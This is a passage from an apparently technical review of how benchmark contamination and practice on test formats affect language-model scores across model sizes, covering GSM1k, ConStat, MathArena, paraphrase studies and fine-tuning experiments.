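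Choosing a separate threshold for each model can also bias comparisons between sizes. The wheel question had a contamination score of 0.115, and the published GSM8K thresholds were 0.12 for the 7B and 13B models, 0.10 for 33B and 0.11 for 65B. The question therefore counted as clean for the two models that got it wrong and as contaminated for the two that got it right. Both placements lower the clean score and raise the estimated gain. One question has little effect, but the procedure tends to produce such placements.

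Meta used one threshold for all three Llama 3 models, which avoids this problem. But it chose the threshold to give the largest significant gain across the three sizes, so the model with the largest gain may have determined the threshold.

### Checks by retraining

An auditor can test a suspicious result by training the model again without the leaked items. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on selecting training data, did this for HellaSwag. Its model scored noticeably higher on the full benchmark than on the clean part, a gap that an audit would count as inflation. But removing the leaked examples did not lower the score, so the flagged items were apparently just easier, at least for that model. The large and nearly equal HellaSwag gains of the three Llama 3 models may have the same cause, in which case they are weak evidence about the effect of model size.

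Stronger exposure to HellaSwag can raise scores. Singh and colleagues cite a test in which Google fine-tuned two Gemini models on web pages containing extracts from the benchmark. Gemini Pro's score rose by 4.9 points and that of the larger Gemini Ultra by 8.2. This is the opposite of the pattern that the ConTAM audit reports for Llama, though fine-tuning on chosen pages is very different from training on them once among trillions of tokens.

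More recently, *Olmo 3* (2025) compared runs of the same 100-billion-token training stage with and without benchmark material. Scores fell substantially on some tests when the material was removed, including SQuAD, for which the Llama 3 audit estimated no gain. The filter also removed the benchmarks' own practice questions, including more than 60,000 from the reading test DROP, so some of the drop may have come from losing legitimate practice rather than leaked test items. GSM8K had leaked completely, so an audit based on matching text would have flagged every question, yet the model did better without the leaked copies. The developers of another open model, Marin 32B, had attributed a similar result to leaked copies whose format did not match the test's.

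Tseng and colleagues also trained clean and contaminated versions of Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, after their comparison of leaked and other sentences proved inconclusive. The training data for the contaminated versions included 82 books that contained LibriSpeech sentences. These versions predicted the leaked sentences better than the clean ones did, and the largest model improved most. Since all the runs used between 15 and 60 billion tokens, this model also had the least text per parameter. Contamination had little effect on speech recognition error rates.

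None of these checks holds headroom constant. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026, a different researcher with the same surname) comes close. It used newly written programming tasks with four options each, where a model can only guess the correct option unless it knows a secret fact. Singh trained two add-on sets of parameters for each model, each on the secrets for a different half of the tasks, so every task could be given to an exposed and an unexposed version of the same model. Comparing the two versions on the same tasks removes differences in difficulty. Unexposed accuracy was about 25% throughout, so both models had the same headroom of about 75 points.

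| Type of task | Gain, Mistral 7B | Gain, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 3.2 | 10.7 |
| Python | 7.2 | 4.3 |

The larger model gained three times as much as the smaller one on database queries but less on Python. Headroom can't explain either difference. However, the models come from different developers, and Singh used a different add-on strength in each of the four cases and a higher sampling temperature for Gemma on database queries. Any of these could have changed which model gained more. The experiment shows that equal headroom does not guarantee equal inflation, but it cannot isolate the effect of parameter count.

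## The view that new items remove the scale effect

Audits of released models compare leaked questions with clean ones, and a difference in difficulty between the two groups can look like an effect of model size. Researchers who test models on new items avoid that problem. They argue that inflation depends on what a model has stored about a particular test item, and that a model cannot have stored anything about an item written after its developers collected the training data. They conclude that inflation on new items is zero for models of any size, and that any lead a larger model has on these items is due to ability.

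On an old test that has leaked, the two parts add up:

larger model's lead = difference in ability + difference in inflation

A new test removes the part of the larger model's lead that comes from leaked items. In the translation experiment, switching to new sentences removed about seven eighths of this false increase.

The argument requires that the models have not seen the new items, which is hard to guarantee. Measuring inflation by subtracting the new score from the old one also requires the two tests to be equally difficult, though ranking models by their new scores alone does not. Most of the evidence below comes from subtraction. If larger models have more inflated scores, they should lose more points between the old test and the new one.

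### Harder items can look like a leak

The precedent from image recognition is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new test, but the better ones lost less than the weaker ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder photographs rather than to overfitting from years of tuning against the old test.

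A uniform difference in difficulty can look like an effect of size, as with the easier leaked items in the audits. If nothing has leaked but the new test halves every model's odds of a correct answer, a model that scored 90% on the old test loses 8 points, one that scored 50% loses 17, and one that scored 10% loses 5.

### How GSM1k was matched to GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They built GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. The data company Scale AI paid people to write the problems, at a total cost of about $180,000, and did not allow the writers to use language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote an original problem that took that many steps.

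A second person then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final quality check. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

Zhang and colleagues checked the match between GSM1k and GSM8K in three ways. In the first, 19 people looked at sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts. Guessing would give 20%, and the difference could be due to chance. In the second, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier, but the difference is well within the variation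 between people.

The third check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on data from before GSM8K's publication. Each model scored about the same on both tests. For GPT-2 this is weak evidence, because even its largest version solved under 1% of the problems on either test.

### What the models lost

Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, from 43.7% on GSM8K to 35.7% on GSM1k. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families also did worse on the new problems, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did about equally well on both. Even the models with large drops solved many new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved half of GSM1k, whereas the much smaller models in the MATH experiment solved almost no renumbered problems.

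Phi-2 also ranks differently when the items are new. On GSM8K it scored 56.6%, slightly ahead of the 55.2% scored by Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. On the new items in GSM1k, the larger model led by 54.4% to 50.4%, so the old test had understated the benefit of size in this comparison.

To find out whether leaks caused the drops, the researchers measured how probable each model found the GSM8K test questions. They used the average log-probability per character, so that models with different tokens could be compared:

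(1/c) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

where c is the number of characters. Models that found the test more probable tended to have larger drops. The paper's abstract gives the strength of this link as a Spearman r² of 0.36, but the main text calls 0.36 the rank correlation itself. The second reading fits the reported p-value of 0.03 better, and it would make r² only about 0.13.

In either case, the probability a model assigns to GSM8K is only weakly linked to its drop on new items. Mixtral-8x22B and its instruction-tuned version had the lowest and highest probabilities of all the models, but similar drops. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops, 7 points, and a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that scores reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this model passed on information about GSM8K solutions. Other developers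 may have picked whichever version of their model did best on GSM8K, which also produces a drop, even if no answers leaked. Comparing models of different sizes is harder still, because larger models assign higher probabilities to almost all text, including text they were not trained on.

### Drops by model size

The published results contain 14 sets of models that differ mainly in size. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each set. A positive drop means the model did worse on GSM1k. The last column comes from a second run, in which the prompt used worked examples from outside GSM8K.

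| Models | GSM8K score | Drop in points | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Chat, 6B → 34B | 43.7 → 68.5 | 8.0 → 3.5 | 5.8 → 2.2 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8B → 70B | 75.2 → 91.4 | 6.2 → 1.4 | 2.3 → 0.8 |
| Llama 3, 8B → 70B | 50.2 → 81.7 | 5.4 → 1.1 | 1.3 → −3.4 |
| Xwin-Math, 7B → 70B | 55.2 → 80.6 | 6.0 → 3.4 | 3.3 → 0.5 |
| Llama 2, 7B → 70B | 14.1 → 55.2 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 1.4 → −1.3 |
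| Mixtral, 8x7B → 8x22B | 59.1 → 76.7 | 3.5 → 2.0 | 1.3 → 0.2 |
| Mixtral Instruct, 8x7B → 8x22B | 66.0 → 87.2 | 3.0 → 2.6 | 1.6 → 0.8 |
| Phi-3 (4k), mini → medium | 78.8 → 87.4 | 4.0 → 2.0 | 0.7 → 1.8 |
| CodeLlama Python, 7B → 34B | 13.1 → 31.2 | 1.3 → 1.0 | 0.1 → 5.6 |
| Phi-3 (128k), mini → medium | 75.7 → 86.9 | 1.1 → 4.4 | 3.5 → −0.5 |
| Gemma, 2B → 7B | 18.5 → 51.9 | 1.5 → 4.3 | 1.6 → 3.6 |
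| Gemma Instruct, 2B → 7B | 11.1 → 32.5 | −0.1 → 2.3 | 0.0 → 2.3 |
| CodeLlama, 7B → 70B | 12.6 → 47.8 | −0.7 → 2.4 | 2.7 → 3.7 |
| CodeLlama Instruct, 7B → 70B | 17.7 → 51.3 | 0.7 → 2.6 | 2.2 → 4.0 |

With the standard prompt, the larger model has the smaller drop in nine of the 14 sets, whereas a simple scale effect would give it the larger drop. In those nine sets, the larger model's lead grew on the new test. Llama 3 70B, for example, led Llama 3 8B by 31.5 points on GSM8K and by 35.8 on GSM1k.

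These differences are not very reliable. A single drop has a standard error of 1 to 2 points, and assuming the two drops in each set are independent, only the Llama 3 Instruct models differ by more than two standard errors. The prompt also matters a lot. Changing it reduced Llama 3 8B's drop from 5.4 points to 1.3. Still, in 11 of the 14 sets, the drop changes with model size in the same direction under both prompts. Intermediate sizes do not always fit the trend. Xwin-Math 13B lost slightly more than the 7B model, and CodeLlama Instruct 34B more than the 70B.

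Whether the drop grows or shrinks with model size seems to depend on how well the models score. In four of the five sets where it grows, the smaller model scored below 20% on GSM8K and the larger one between 32% and 52%. In most of the sets where it shrinks, the smaller model already scored above 40%. Harder new items would produce much the same pattern, as in the calculation above. But the people who tried both tests did not find GSM1k harder, and several of the strongest models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did slightly better on it.

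Headroom is a more likely reason for at least part of the decline. Llama 3 Instruct 8B scored 69% on GSM1k, so its drop of 6.2 points is 20% of its headroom. The 70B model scored 90%, and its drop of 1.4 points is 14%. As shares of headroom, the drops of the two Yi models are nearly equal, at 12% and 10%, and the order of the Xwin-Math models reverses, with 12% at 7B and 15% at 70B. These shares are very uncertain for the strongest models, because an error of one point is a tenth of the headroom of a model that scores 90%.

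### Mistral Large

Zhang and colleagues discuss one model in particular. Mistral Large scored 85.3% on GSM8K and 85.4% on GSM1k, and they describe it as the only model in the Mistral family with no sign of overfitting. (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 lost only 0.9 points, which is not a significant drop either.)

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the leading models' scores drop only slightly on new items. These models may reason well enough to solve new problems of this kind even if they have seen the old ones, or their developers may have been more careful to keep test items out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues favour the first explanation because Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data of only its largest model.

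The first explanation allows Mistral Large to have memorised as much of GSM8K as its smaller relatives. Mistral 7B lost 2.7 points and had 64 points of headroom on GSM1k, so by the headroom argument it had memorised about 4% of GSM8K. If Mistral Large had memorised the same share, it would have lost only about 0.6 points, because it can already solve most of the problems. That loss is smaller than the standard error of its drop, which is about 1.4 points. Mistral Large could have memorised almost a fifth of GSM8K without a statistically significant drop.

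GSM1k therefore provides little evidence about whether larger models memorise more, but it is relevant to the practical concern that leaks exaggerate the value of size. On an easy test, a leak can't raise strong models' scores much, so it may help small models more.

GSM1k could also serve as a new test only for a limited time. Scale AI kept the problems private at first but promised to publish them by June 2025, so models trained since then may have had them in their training data.

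### Correcting for difficulty

Dekoninck and colleagues point out that slight differences between GSM8K and GSM1k could explain some of the drops. Their own method, ConStat, corrects for such differences by finding a model's rank among about 20 reference models on the comparison test, then looking up the score that has the same rank on the original test:

expected original score = F_old⁻¹(F_new(score on the comparison test))

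F_new gives the share of reference models at or below a given score on the comparison test, and F_old⁻¹ converts that share into an expected score on the original. Any excess over this expected score counts as contamination. Dekoninck and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the reference scores and get a margin of error by repeating the calculation with random selections of models and questions.

The comparison test can consist of reworded old items, new items in the same style, or a different benchmark for the same skill, and the choice greatly affects the contamination estimate. When the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on reworded GSM8K questions, its score rose by 50 points more on those questions than on unseen ones. A comparison with another rewording of the same questions showed no contamination, while a comparison with new questions gave an estimate of 56 points. Across 61 models the team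 trained for this purpose, the estimates from new questions were close to the true effects (r² = 0.94).

For released models, these estimates often show more contamination in the larger member of a family. ConStat found significant contamination in Llama 3 70B on ARC but not in the 8B model, and in Yi-34B on ARC and HellaSwag but not in Yi-6B. But in the GSM1k results, the smaller Llama 3 and Yi models lost more accuracy. The only Qwen1.5 model with a significant result on new questions was the 4B version on GSM8K. It scored only 6.5% on the original test, while the 1.8B version scored 31%, so a problem with its answer format is a more likely cause than a leak.

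Statistical significance is a crude basis for comparing model sizes, because an estimate can fall just short of the threshold. The next table instead shows the published estimates from new questions, averaged across GSM8K, ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU.

| Models | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8B and 70B | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 2.1 | 1.2 |
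| Llama 2 Instruct, 7B and 70B | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen1.5 Instruct, 1.8B and 110B | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Phi-3, mini and medium | −5.3 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 1.1 Instruct, 2B and 7B | −1.1 | 0.7 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B and 7B | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The estimate is higher for the larger model in seven of the eight rows, but this apparent, modest scale effect could come from the new questions and not from leaks of the old ones. Many of the estimates are negative, and a leak cannot make a model do worse on the old test than expected. Phi-3 mini did much better on the new questions than its original scores would suggest. GPT-4 Turbo wrote those questions, and machine-written questions may be relatively easy for small models, especially Phi models, which Microsoft trained on a lot of machine-written text.

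The correction could also hide a scale effect. If inflation grew with size in every family, the reference models would show it too, and the curve would include the extra points of large models as part of normal performance. ConStat can show that a model is more contaminated than others of similar strength, but not that strong models in general are more contaminated than weak ones.

The two methods give different results even for single models on GSM8K. Phi-2 lost 6.3 points on GSM1k, but ConStat's estimate for it is −0.3. For Mistral 7B, the figures are 2.7 and 8.3. With differences this large, we can't tell from either set of results whether drops of a few points grow or shrink with model size.

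### Recall of old and new problems at three sizes

Testing whether models can recite the items checks the argument more directly. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each maths problem and counted how often they completed the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems and correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems without seeing the full question. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which was published after both models, neither model completed any problem.

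The same experiment on Qwen3 base models compares three sizes. AMC and AIME are American school competitions.

| Test | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 21.8 | 32.0 | 43.6 |
| AMC | 33.7 | 41.0 | 48.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exact completions rise steadily with the number of parameters on the three older tests, but there are none at any size on the two newer ones. This is the clearest support for the view that new items remove the effect of size on memory. The age of a test alone does not explain the difference, because all three models also completed under 1% of the problems in MinervaMath, an older public test that they had apparently not memorised.

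The results also suggest that long training does not always make models forget leaked items. Developers trained Qwen models on up to 36 trillion tokens, which would be about 9,000 tokens per parameter for the 4B model and 2,600 for the 14B. Both models can still recite many test problems, though nobody outside the company knows how many copies the training data contained or when during training they appeared.

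It is much less clear that the larger models' better memory inflated their scores more. Given only 60% of each MATH-500 question, the 14B model answered 49.6% correctly and the 4B model 31.4%, a gap of 18 points. Given the full questions, they scored 74.0% and 68.0%, a gap of 6 points. The larger model could presumably have solved many of the problems it had memorised anyway. On LiveMathBench, the models scored 11% and 6% with full questions. This 5-point gap is close to the one on MATH-500, but LiveMathBench is far harder and has only 100 problems, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

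Further training can also hide memorised text. The post-trained versions of the same Qwen3 models completed only 5.2%, 5.8% and 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems.

Old items can also mislead researchers about training methods. Several teams had reported that Qwen models improve at maths when they receive random rewards during reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour the answers that earn rewards. Wu and colleagues reproduced the improvement on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They then wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of any length, so that every problem is new. On these problems, correct rewards produced steady gains, but random rewards produced no reliable improvement. Memory may not fully explain the difference. The same model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the usual chat format and 72.2% without it, so random rewards may partly have taught it to cope with the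 format.

### Tests with a date

Commissioning a new test is expensive, and the test does not stay new after it is used. Yearly competitions supply new problems without this cost. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems with their publication dates, so evaluators can separate problems published before a model's training data was collected from those published after. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to mathematics, running models on each competition within hours or days of its release. By autumn 2025 it had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems.

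The comparison of AIME 2024 with AIME 2025 uses the scores of human competitors to adjust for difficulty. If the top tenth of humans scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, a model should show a similar decline. This works like ConStat's correction, except that humans have not trained on leaked copies of the test. It assumes that problems that are harder for humans are equally harder for models.

Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison would predict, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent university-run competition. Balunovic and colleagues suggest that HMMT problems are less likely to be in training sets. They do not compare the excess across model sizes, so the result is good evidence of inflation but does not show whether inflation varies with model size.

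The MathArena scores on the 2025 problems alone cover several model sizes. In January 2025, shortly before that year's AIME and HMMT, DeepSeek released six smaller models trained on the output of its reasoning model R1, and the MathArena results include four of them.

| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 20.0 | 11.7 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 49.2 | 31.7 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 60.0 | 33.3 |
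| R1-Distill 70B | 55.0 | 33.3 |

The 14B model did more than twice as well as the 1.5B model on problems that neither could have seen in training. If the argument for new items is right, this gap reflects a real difference in ability. Beyond 14B, more parameters made little clear difference, but the 70B model was built on a Llama model and the others on Qwen models, so they differ in more than size.

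Each of these competitions has only 30 problems. The published margins of error are about 9 points for a model that scores 50%. They are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the four attempts at each problem were independent, and a model that solves a problem once will often solve it again.

New competition problems can also closely resemble older ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, and one HMMT problem, in similar form on older pages. Most of these problems were easy, and the team does not think they changed the overall results. But such near-copies make a recent publication date weaker evidence that a problem is new to a model.

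New items also prevent contamination only in models whose training data predates them. Most of the top entries in the 2025 results are models released after the competitions, and the leaderboard marks them for that reason. GPT-5 averaged 91% over four competitions, and Balunovic and colleagues expected contests of this kind to become too easy as early as 2026. Scores that high can hide real differences between model sizes. OpenAI's open models with 20 and 120 billion parameters scored 89% and 90% on AIME 2025, but 75% and 90% on the harder HMMT.

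## The view that new items remove only part of it

Researchers who expect less from new items accept that no model can have memorised them, but they argue that memory of particular items is only one of the advantages a model can have on a test. It may also have trained on close equivalents of the items, or have had a lot of practice at that kind of task in that format. Such practice still helps when someone writes new items in the same style:

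larger model's lead on new items = difference in general ability + difference in narrow practice

A gain from practice is not inflation by the definition used so far, because it does not depend on having seen the test items. It can still make a model look better than it would on another test of the same skill. Practice changes the gap between large and small models only if one of them benefits more, and there is much less evidence on that than on the practice itself.

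### Reworded questions

Test makers can also refresh a benchmark by rewording its questions, which is much cheaper than writing new ones. If a model's answers depend on the exact wording, its score should fall. *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MMLU with 27 open models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters and five GPT models. Claude 3.5 Haiku reworded the questions without changing the answer options. DeepSeek 3 produced a second reworded version, which only the open models took.

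Their method, C-BOD, counts the questions that a model answers correctly only in the original wording (b) and only in the new wording (c). If wording made no difference, b and c would be about equal. The team tests this with

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

With Claude's rewording, the open models lost an average of 2.15% of their correct answers. The paper's headline figure of 2.75% covers only the models with significant differences. Both are shares of correct answers, so the drops in points are smaller. Gemma 2B's drop of 1.86%, for example, is about 0.9 points. The fitted relation with size is

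drop in % = 0.609 × ln(parameters in billions) + 1.303

This predicts a drop of 1.3% for a 1B model and 3.3% for a 27B model. With DeepSeek's rewording, the predicted drops are 0.6% and 3.1%.

Individual models fall far from this line. In the published results for Claude's rewording, size accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the open models' drops, and the original score accounts for about 29%. The table compares the smallest and largest models in each of six families.

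| Models | Original score | Drop in %, Claude's rewording | Drop in %, DeepSeek's rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B → 27B | 47 → 73 | 1.86 → 3.45 | 1.56 → 3.85 |
| Llama, 1B → 8B | 28 → 46 | 0.08 → 1.58 | −0.08 → 1.92 |
| Phi, 3.8B → 14.7B | 56 → 77 | 0.72 → 2.72 | −0.56 → 2.28 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B → 14B | 39 → 67 | 0.22 → 1.48 | −0.60 → 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B → 7B | 38 → 59 | 4.63 → 3.06 | 2.94 → 2.58 |
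| Yi, 6B → 9B | 63 → 66 | 4.06 → 1.82 | 4.20 → 1.77 |

Cohen-Inger and colleagues single out Llama as more stable than the other families. Its drops are below the fitted line but still grow with size. Yi, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are clearer exceptions. Qwen3's drop with Claude's rewording peaked at 4.04% in the 4B model. Among the GPT models, GPT-4o lost less than GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5 mini lost less than the smaller GPT-5 nano.

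The paper's example of growth with size, the Gemma family, is doubtful. The published DeepSeek results for Gemma 4B and 12B are identical to those for Qwen 4B and GLM 9B, which looks like a copying error. Gemma 7B also lost slightly less than Gemma 2B.

A model with more correct answers can lose more of them on new items, even as a percentage. Suppose rewording makes a share f of the questions so unclear that every model has to guess among four options. A model that originally scored s% then loses f × (s − 25) points, or a share f × (1 − 25/s) of its correct answers. If f is 5%, that share is 0.5% for a score of 28, 2.3% for a score of 47 and 3.3% for a score of 73. These figures are not far from the drops of Llama 1B, Gemma 2B and Gemma 27B, although the calculation assumes no memorisation.

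Some of the rewordings were probably unclear or wrong, despite automatic checks and manual review. In one published example, "7 divided by the reciprocal of the larger integer" became "seven divided by the larger integer", which gives a different equation. A smaller trial on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, also suggests that memorised wording is not the main cause. Cohen-Inger and colleagues think models have had little exposure to GPQA, yet five of the six models they tested lost between 4% and 15% of their correct answers at the mildest level of rewording.

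### Later paraphrase studies

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight models of 7 to 34 billion parameters 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and a hard subset of MATH, with about 20 rewordings per problem. They counted a problem as lost if the model solved the original but failed at least one rewording, and as recovered if it failed the original but solved at least one rewording. Losses minus recoveries rose almost linearly with the original score (r = 0.98). The researchers conclude that the scores of the best models on a benchmark depend most on its wording.

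A relation like this would appear even if all models were equally sensitive to wording, because a model can only lose a problem it had solved and only recover one it had failed. If every model lost a share *a* of its correct answers and recovered a share *b* of its wrong ones, the difference would be

*a* × score − *b* × (1 − score) = (*a* + *b*) × score − *b*

which is a straight line. As a share of their correct answers, the strongest models actually lost less. On GSM8K, GPT-OSS-20B lost 60% of its correct answers and Mistral 7B lost 94%. The figures were 71% and 74% on MMLU, and 74% and 100% on the MATH problems.

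These losses are so high partly because failing one of about 20 rewordings counts as failing the problem. A model that solves each rewording 95% of the time would solve all 20 only 36% of the time if its errors were independent. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of model size, since the largest of the eight models, a 34B model built for programming, was one of the weakest.

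Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, covered more models and a wider range of sizes. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then tested 34 models on them. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases, five did about the same and one did better. The models' rankings barely changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

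Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, those with higher scores also gave more consistent answers across paraphrases (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models the correlation was −0.51. The weakest small models may explain much of this reversal. Six of them have almost the same near-chance scores on all six benchmarks, as if they always picked the same option, which would make their answers perfectly consistent.

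So the later studies do not support the idea that larger models depend more on wording. The C-BOD trend also conflicts with the GSM1k results, in which the larger model of a family more often had the smaller drop. However, the two tests measure different things, because GSM1k has new problems, whereas a reworded question keeps its old content and answer. A model that has memorised the answer may still get the reworded question right, and awkward phrasing may cause errors even in a model that has never seen the original. Even if larger models did rely more on familiar phrasing, that would help them on new items only where the writers imitated the old style.

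### Near-copies in the training data

A new item can closely resemble something a model has already trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues found equivalents of test items in Olmo 3's training data, and also measured the effect of training on such equivalents. They fine-tuned the 7B version of Olmo 3 on half of a test, using either exact copies or AI-written equivalents, then scored it on both halves and on a related test. For MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, the related test was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles. For MBPP, it was HumanEval.

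| Training items | Score before | Half used in training | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, equivalents | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 → 29.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP, equivalents | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

Nearly all of the gain on MuSR carried over to items the model had not trained on. Exact copies therefore inflated the score by only 0.6 points (21.9 − 21.3), and a newly written MuSR item would presumably have become about 20 points easier too. But the score on TrueDetective hardly changed, so the model had learned to do MuSR items rather than to solve mysteries in general.

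The result was different on MBPP, where the model mostly learned those particular answers from exact copies, with an inflation of 14.2 points. Equivalents helped about as much on the other half and also raised the HumanEval score by 12 points, which looks more like real programming skill. On ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, equivalents hardly helped, and one kind made the model worse.

The MuSR result shows why a new item of an old type may not be independent of the old ones. The items in a benchmark often share a format and a few solution methods, so a model trained on a hundred of them has practised those methods. A new test that closely matches an old one, as GSM1k does, keeps the features that make this practice useful.

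Smaller amounts of contamination had a similar effect. The team took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with equivalents of MuSR items, four for each of 125 items. They had found equivalents of MBPP items in Olmo 3's data at roughly the same rate. The table shows by how much each contaminated model outscored a clean one.

| Model | Items with equivalents in training | Other MuSR items |
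|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

At least two thirds of the gain carried over in each model. The rate may not be realistic for MuSR, since the team found no equivalents of MuSR items in Olmo 3's data. In the earlier experiments with half a test, the training examples also included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, so some of those gains may come from imitating a stronger model.

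The three models are too close in size, and too different otherwise, to show whether larger models benefit more, but there are some indirect reasons to expect it. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning push their parameters in the same direction during training. Training on an equivalent of a test item would then be more like training on the item itself for a large model than for a small one. The paper also finds that the number of texts with the same meaning increases rapidly as training sets grow. That would affect newer models generally, but not the comparison between two sizes trained on the same data.

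Huang and colleagues found that larger models retain more of what they learn from rare examples, so larger models may also learn more from scattered practice. But in the translation experiment, both models improved on new sentences, and their gains were almost equal relative to their clean scores.

### Practice on the task

Training can also prepare a model for a test without including anything equivalent to the test's items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. From late 2023, developers increasingly added question-and-answer data to pre-training or chose their data by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers do not regard this as cheating, but it makes models harder to compare.

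To measure its effect, they fitted scores on MMLU and GSM8K to the equation

score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

C is the compute used for pre-training, and c is the value of log C at which scores begin to rise above r, the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

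They then trained every model on the same practice data before testing it. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths examples. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the newer models' advantage disappeared.

The newer models' advantage depended on the question format, which suggests that practice at choosing a lettered option had helped them. On ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators usually compare the probabilities a model gives to the text of each answer, and newer models had no clear advantage under this method. They had a large advantage when the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does. On MMLU, the advantage disappeared when the researchers scored the probabilities of the answer texts instead. Memory of particular test items would not easily explain this pattern.

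New items do not remove this advantage. The newer models were also ahead on all five tests the researchers took from a newer leaderboard, whose creators had chosen them partly because they seemed uncontaminated. After equal practice, their lead fell to 0.2 points or less on GPQA, whose creators restrict access to the questions, and on MuSR, which was then very recent. It shrank by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems, possibly because the practice data suited those tests less well. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, and when the researchers cut these to four, the remaining lead was no longer significant. The researchers doubt that constantly renewing benchmarks can correct for practice.

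Comparing newer and older models does not isolate the effect of size, and none of the newer models had more than 20 billion parameters. But the same experiments show how practice can change how much size appears to matter. Without practice, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² computing operations, the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of Pythia 410M.

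The smaller models evidently had some of the knowledge that MMLU tests but could not show it in that format. A new multiple-choice test would also have underrated them, and part of a larger model's lead would have come from skill with the format. This may not be true of recent models, because developers now give even small ones plenty of practice with multiple-choice questions. Such practice can therefore widen the gap between model sizes when it is scarce and narrow it when it is common.

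Equal fine-tuning is a promising correction, but it is hard to keep the training equal across model sizes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained models above 10 billion parameters at a tenth of the learning rate they used for most smaller ones, so the same examples may not have trained them equally. The procedure also took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, and it requires suitable practice data and the ability to fine-tune every model.

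### Refreshing a test automatically

In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that the 448 questions of GPQA cost more than $120,000 to produce. They tested 20 cheaper ways to update an existing benchmark. Sixteen keep the meaning of each question, for example by replacing words with synonyms, translating the text or adding wrong options. In the other four, an AI model writes a different question based on the original.

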